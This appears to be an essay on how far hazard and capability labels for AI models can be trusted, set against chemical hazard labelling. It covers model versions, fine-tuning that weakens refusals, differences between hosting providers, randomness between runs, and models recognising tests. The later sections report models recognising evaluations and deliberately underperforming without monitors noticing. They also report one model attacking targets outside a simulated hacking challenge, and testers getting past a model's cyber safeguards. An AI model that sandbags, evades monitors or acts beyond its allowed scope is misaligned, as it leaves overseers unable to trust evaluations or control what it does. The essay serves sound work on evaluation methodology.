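The safest claim is the minimum a model has shown in testing. For example, Mythos Preview took over a simulated, undefended network in 3 of 10 attempts with up to 100 million tokens. If the successes were genuine, no later discovery can make that claim false. Such a result can be enough to support a high rating but not a low one, because the model may be capable of more than the test showed.

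An estimated ceiling needs much more evidence. The testers have to specify the attacker, show that they had at least as much skill, money and access as that attacker, and date the estimate. The performance curve should have levelled off in the strongest harness they could find, and they need enough failed attempts to rule out a small but useful success rate. The gpt-oss study comes fairly close to meeting these conditions for biology, but less close for hacking. Even when the conditions are met, the ceiling is an estimate that assumes the model wasn't underperforming on purpose.

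When testers can't meet those conditions, they can still make a judgment with a margin. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes and judged the model a low-risk improvement on its predecessor. It gave a range of 75 to 350 minutes, so readers could see how far off the estimate might be. For GPT-5.6 Sol the range was too wide to be much use, but METR still concluded, from other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, that the model didn't reach OpenAI's "Critical" level for AI self-improvement. That conclusion may well be right, but it is a judgment rather than a measured limit. Most ratings below a threshold are probably judgments too, even when the label is a single word.

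## Whether a model's name fixes its behaviour

Every test result applies to the copy of the model that the testers had. A label reports the result under the model's name, so the reader has to assume that the name still refers to the same thing. Chemists can usually assume this because a pure substance under fixed conditions behaves the same in every laboratory. A chemist can use a rate constant measured decades ago without repeating the work.

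### What chemists add to a substance's name

Even in chemistry, a name alone is sometimes not enough to identify a hazard. White and red phosphorus both consist only of phosphorus atoms. White phosphorus is made of strained four-atom molecules and can catch fire in air just above room temperature, so people store it under water. In red phosphorus the atoms form larger networks, and the solid is stable enough to use in the striking strip on a matchbox. The GHS hazard statement for white phosphorus is H250, "Catches fire spontaneously if exposed to air", and for red phosphorus it is H228, "Flammable solid".

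A substance's hazard also depends on its particle size. An aluminium saucepan is safe on a gas flame, but a cloud of aluminium powder can explode. The EU's list of hazardous substances has one entry for aluminium powder that can ignite by itself and another for powder that the manufacturer has stabilised. Small impurities can also change the hazard class. Transport rules treat ammonium nitrate as an oxidiser if it contains no more than 0.2% combustible material, but may treat it as an explosive above that.

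Regulators therefore specify form, concentration and impurities where they matter, and suppliers print a batch number that links each drum to its analysis. With these additions, a chemical's name fixes its behaviour, at least for practical purposes, and a buyer can check that the contents match the label. A model's name leaves out more, and a longer description can supply only some of what is missing.

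### Several models under one name

From 6 August 2026, the name "GPT-5.6 Sol" referred to two models. OpenAI put an updated version into ChatGPT but kept the July version in Codex and ChatGPT Work. It distinguished them by month in its safety document and explained that the new version did not replace the old one.

The shared rating of "High" probably did no harm here, because the versions had similar scores. On a test of predicting which proteins will bind to a target, the July version scored 7.6% and the August version 5.3%, both below OpenAI's warning line of 30%.

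OpenAI reached the August ratings partly without new tests. It ran the cyber tests on near-final versions, because it did no later training aimed at cyber skills. It didn't rerun its AI self-improvement tests, because the two versions had done about equally well on several general tests. It also skipped one of its three biology tests for "Critical", in which a model predicts how well altered virus shells will package. The rating depended on a majority of the three, and the other two results were already below their warning lines. That reasoning is sound, although the skipped test was the one on which the July version had come closest to the line (0.529 against 0.600).

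Updates released under the same name can make a bigger difference to safety behaviour. The table shows how often three versions of GPT-5.5 Instant, an earlier ChatGPT model, stayed within OpenAI's rules on deliberately difficult tests.

| Subject of the test | Original version | May update | June update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gore | 60.4% | 79.7% | 82.7% |
| Self-harm, single responses | 84.4% | 87.5% | 93.7% |
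| Self-harm, long simulated conversations | 83.9% | 85.2% | 96.7% |
| Hate | 100% | 100% | 96.5% |

Most of the scores improved, but the one for hate fell slightly. The name "GPT-5.5 Instant" doesn't reflect these changes. The version is one more condition to state, and adding the month would have been enough.

Testers also need the version that the company releases. AISI's experts found a way round GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards after six hours, and OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. AISI could not verify that the final safeguards worked, because the copy it received had a configuration problem.

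### Fine-tuned copies

Companies often fine-tune a model on their own examples to suit their work. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) reports that four small open-weight models had about 2,700 tagged derivatives between them on Hugging Face.

Fine-tuning on harmless data can unintentionally weaken a model's refusals. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small models, one from Meta and one from Mistral, on two ordinary collections of questions and answers with every safety-related question removed. They then gave the original and fine-tuned models 440 unsafe requests. In every case, the fine-tuned model fulfilled a substantially larger share than the original.

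They also repeated each round of training five times, changing only the random seed, a number that determines things like the order of the examples. In the most extreme case, one copy of Meta's model fulfilled 73% of the unsafe requests and another fulfilled 82%. The two copies had the same training data and settings, though some of the gap may come from randomness in the answers.

When Fraser and colleagues trained Meta's model on its own answers, it was much less harmful afterwards than when they trained it on human-written answers to the same questions. This suggests that most of the damage comes from the unfamiliar content rather than the mechanics of fine-tuning. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports the same kind of damage in two other small models after training on school mathematics, though less than after training on harmful examples. Larger models may be damaged less.

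If fine-tuning weakens a model's refusals, a hazard rating that already assumes an attacker can remove them is still correct, but a label for a product that relies on them no longer is. Fine-tuning can also add dangerous skills, which OpenAI tried to do in its gpt-oss study, and the original hazard rating could then be too low.

Stating the conditions isn't enough for a fine-tuned copy, because the same fine-tuning recipe can give noticeably different results. For health hazards, the GHS lets chemical suppliers classify some untested mixtures from data on a similar mixture. Fraser and colleagues' results are a reason not to classify refusals this way, and to have whoever fine-tunes a model test the copy they intend to use.

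### The same model on different computers

Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, found 23 companies selling access to the open-weight DeepSeek-V3/R1 models. They argue that customers are buying a service, defined by the provider and the time of measurement as well as the model. They compared prices, speeds and limits on text length, but not the quality of the answers.

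In *Token Arena*, Gao, Wang and Yu (2026) compared the quality of 19 services running gpt-oss-120B. Six of the services stored the model's weights in 8 bits each instead of 16, which makes the model cheaper to run but rounds off the weights. On average, these six scored 5.5 points lower on one set of mathematics problems and 9 points lower on AIME 2025, a school mathematics competition.

These figures are rough. Gao and colleagues give the widest gap on AIME as 9.5 points in one place and 12.5 in another. The competition has only 30 questions, so 9 points is fewer than three questions. OpenAI also released gpt-oss with most of its weights already rounded to about 4 bits, so it is odd that going from 16 bits to 8 would lower scores so much. The services may have differed in other ways.

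*Why benchmarking is hard*, by the research group Epoch AI, reports that when the group ran several open models through different providers, the choice of provider was the biggest source of variation in their scores. Some providers, for example, cut answers off early or allowed shorter answers than they advertised. Amazon's service, reached through an intermediary, never received the requested reasoning effort for gpt-oss, so the low, medium and high settings all performed the same. A tester who selected "high" there would have reported a high-effort result for a model that never received that setting.

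A company that runs its own model can change its behaviour too. In the spring of 2026, users complained that Claude had got worse at programming. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in its products:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium.
- On 26 March, it introduced a bug that made Claude lose its earlier reasoning at every turn once a session had been idle for an hour.
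- On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words or fewer.

Anthropic had tested the instruction for weeks without seeing a problem. When it later removed lines from the instructions one at a time and used a broader set of tests, one test showed a 3% drop. Anthropic reversed all three changes by 20 April. Customers who connected their own software directly to the models saw no change, so for seven weeks a model with the same name performed better or worse depending on where people used it.

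Differences in hosting strengthen the case for stating conditions such as the provider, the reasoning effort and the limit on answer length. But a customer often can't see whether a provider has kept to these conditions, and Anthropic itself took more than a week to find the bug.

Chemists can check a substance's purity by its melting point, which an impurity usually lowers. Gao and colleagues propose a similar check for models. They send 1,024 fixed prompts to a service, compare the probabilities it gives to each possible next token with those from a trusted copy, and turn the difference into a score out of 100. The 16-bit services averaged 99.7 and the 8-bit ones 92.1. The method could catch an unannounced change, provided the service gives access to its probabilities and a trusted copy exists.

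### Different results from the same setup

A reaction in a flask involves so many molecules that their individual collisions average out, and the chemist measures a steady rate. An AI agent's attempt at a task is more like the path of a single molecule, because the software usually draws each token at random, using probabilities the model assigns. A setting called temperature, unrelated to heat, controls how often it draws an unlikely token.

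Two runs of the same model on the same task can differ even at temperature 0, where the software always picks the most likely token. Computers round numbers slightly differently depending on how they divide up the work, and this can change which of two almost equally likely tokens is picked. The agent may then read a different file or try a different command, which changes the steps that follow.

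In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran six combinations of model and temperature ten times each, in two harnesses, on 500 software repairs. Each setup's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6 percentage points. One model at temperature 0 scored from 19.8% to 25.2%.

A few points can matter near a warning line. Suppose the line is 50%, a model's true average is 48%, and its scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. A single run has about a 9% chance of reaching the line. The average of ten runs has a standard deviation of 1.5/√10, or about 0.5 points, and would almost never reach it.

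The average can also hide considerable variation between runs. In *WatchPoint* (2026), two runs at temperature 0 that should have been identical disagreed on 113 of 980 web-programming tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues gave one model five tries per task. It solved 52.9% of tasks at least once but only 15.5% every time, and the second figure is the better guide for a company that wants dependable work.

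Refusals also vary. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested medium-sized models on harmful requests and found that the average rate at which their decisions flipped rose from 7.8% at temperature 0 to 19.4% at temperature 1. It recommends asking each question at least three times.

The stated conditions should include the sampling temperature. In the same harness, one of the models Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 20.4% of the tasks at temperature 0 and 31.4% at temperature 1, a far bigger gap than chance could produce. Scores still vary between runs at a fixed temperature, so the sheet behind the label should also give the number of runs and the spread of their scores.

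### Models that recognise a test

Testing sodium does not change how it reacts, but AI models can often detect when they are being tested and may behave differently as a result.

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, gave GPT-5.5 an incentive to do badly by setting up a context in which high scores might lead the developer to block its release or train the skill out of it. GPT-5.5 still answered every question correctly on two versions of the test and 99.6% on a third. But in 52% of the samples from the third version, its written reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it had recognised a test, and in some it named the kind of test. None of the samples without the incentive showed such signs.

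The scores show that GPT-5.5 had the knowledge, because a model can deliberately score below its ability but not above it. They are weaker evidence about whether it would hide that knowledge if it thought the stakes were real. A model's ability to recognise a test therefore casts more doubt on low hazard ratings than on high ones. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, when told to, can deliberately underperform on tests without the monitors noticing.

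Apollo also found signs of test recognition in 41.1% of Astra's samples at one effort setting and 50.6% at the highest. It concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour in these tests were not substantial evidence about the model either way.

Recognising a test can also make a model look worse behaved than it is. AISI put Astra in simulated hacking challenges where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 samples, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly. It often considered, correctly, that it might be in a simulation. If it attacked only when it had concluded this, the result is much weaker evidence of what it would do on a real network, but AISI didn't yet know whether that was the case. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well leading models recognise tests, also warns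 that recognition can skew results in either direction.

There is evidence that recognising a test changes a model's behaviour less than one might expect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which models that said they were in a test behaved much as they otherwise would. But the paper also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

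A model's written output does not always show what it has recognised. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internal activity of six open-weight models and found that all six distinguished tests from real use somewhere in their layers. Apollo made a related point about GPT-5.6 Sol, in remarks quoted by Forkast. A model that mentions tests less often may recognise them less often, or it may recognise them without mentioning them.

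More realistic tests help. OpenAI replayed over 54,000 programming tasks from its own staff's past work, with software simulating the tools. When a second model had to choose between the real record and Astra's simulated one, it picked the simulated one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. Astra's reasoning mentioned a possible test in 9.6% of these tasks. That is well below Apollo's figures, but Apollo ran a different kind of test.

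Even if a sheet lists every tool, setting and token limit correctly, the model might behave differently outside the test. The testers would also have to report how they looked for underperformance, for example by reading the model's reasoning or by training it to do its best on similar tasks. Apollo Research (2026) points out that, under the EU Code, developers should both reduce the risk of underperformance in tests and keep a safety margin for uncertainty.

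### Tools that the model makes for itself

A chemist can list the reagents before an experiment starts. Listing a model's tools in advance is harder if the model can run code, because it can write and use a tool that isn't on the list.

*Live-SWE-agent* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a harness that lets a model write its own tools as it works. The model starts with only a command line. After each step, the harness prompts the model to consider whether a new tool would help, and the model can write one as a short program. In one task the model had to repair software that reads library catalogue records, so it wrote a program to display those records in readable form, a tool too specialised for a designer to include in a general-purpose harness.

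All four models tested on 500 software repairs did better this way than in the plain harness. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved the most, from 70.6% to 75.4%, and the others gained a little over 3 points each. Each result came from one attempt per task, and Bjarnason and colleagues found gaps of up to 6 points between runs of a single setup on the same benchmark. Any one of these gains could therefore be luck, but gains in all four models are some evidence of a real effect.

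Models differ in how well they make tools. In *Tool-Genesis*, Xia, Hu and colleagues (2026) had models build tools from a general description of what was needed, and found that small early flaws grew into large failures. Developers can train models in this skill. *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a small model that learned to write tools it could use reliably. The paper also describes an earlier method in which a model keeps the tools it made for one problem and uses them on the next, so its results depend on the order of the problems.

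The ability to develop tools also matters for hacking. One of OpenAI's tests for GPT-5.5 had the model attack real, widely used software over several days, partly to measure whether it could develop tools suited to each target.

Zhang and colleagues' formula B(M, H) treats the model M and the harness H as separate inputs. If the model adds to the harness as it works, the final H depends on M, and the tester can state only the starting H. Similarly, nitrocellulose, used in old film stock, slowly gives off nitrogen oxides that speed up its own decay. But chemists know what those products are, whereas nobody can list in advance all the programs a model might write.

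Naming the starting tools is still worthwhile, but "command line" on a label covers far more than it seems to. A reader learns more from the permissions, which determine whether the model could write and run its own code, install software, reach the internet and keep files from one task to the next. For instance, OpenAI blocked installations when it ran ExploitGym on Astra, so a user who allows them has a different setup even if the listed tools are the same.

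### A version, a date and reasons to retest

A label first needs to identify the version. For a model that a company runs itself, a dated name such as "GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026" would do, as long as the company changes the date whenever it changes the weights. For an open-weight model, the developer can publish a hash, which is a short code calculated from the file. Any change to the file changes the hash, so a user can check a downloaded copy in minutes. The hash doesn't show which settings a provider uses, so the sheet should list them.

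The label also needs the date of the test, because the harnesses available to attackers, among other things, can change while the version stays the same. The report may also change. OpenAI revised its Astra document on three dates within a month of publishing it, and one revision corrected health scores from a wrongly configured test.

The label or its sheet should list the events that call for a new test. If every small change triggered a full set of hazard tests, developers would either stop making improvements or ignore the rule. Anthropic has promised to run a broad set of quality tests on each model whenever it changes Claude Code's standing instructions. Both quality and hazard testing could start with a quick check, followed by a full test only if the check gives a reason for one.

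| Event | Quick check | When to run the full hazard tests |
|---|---|---|
| New weights under an old name | Rerun the tests on which the old version came closest to a warning line | The score rises by more than chance explains, or falls within the safety margin |
| Fine-tuning | Repeat the refusal tests on the finished copy | The training involved biology, hacking or the use of tools |
| New provider or default setting | Compare answers to a fixed set of prompts | The new setup performs better than the one tested |
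| New tools or permissions | Rerun a few long tasks | The model completes tasks that it failed before |
| A much better harness, or signs of deliberate underperformance | None | At once |

A quick check needs enough runs to distinguish a real change from chance. If the standard deviation between runs is 1.5 points, two runs of each version are enough for a 3-point change to equal two standard errors. Detecting a 1-point change as clearly would take 18 runs of each, which is hardly worth the money unless the model is very close to a threshold.

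No single company would see all these events. The developer knows when it has changed the weights, but the provider may be the only one that knows it has rounded them, and only the customer knows what it used for fine-tuning or which tools it has connected. The list therefore has to specify who must retest as well as when. For an open-weight model, the developer can publish a new label but can't attach it to copies that people have already downloaded.
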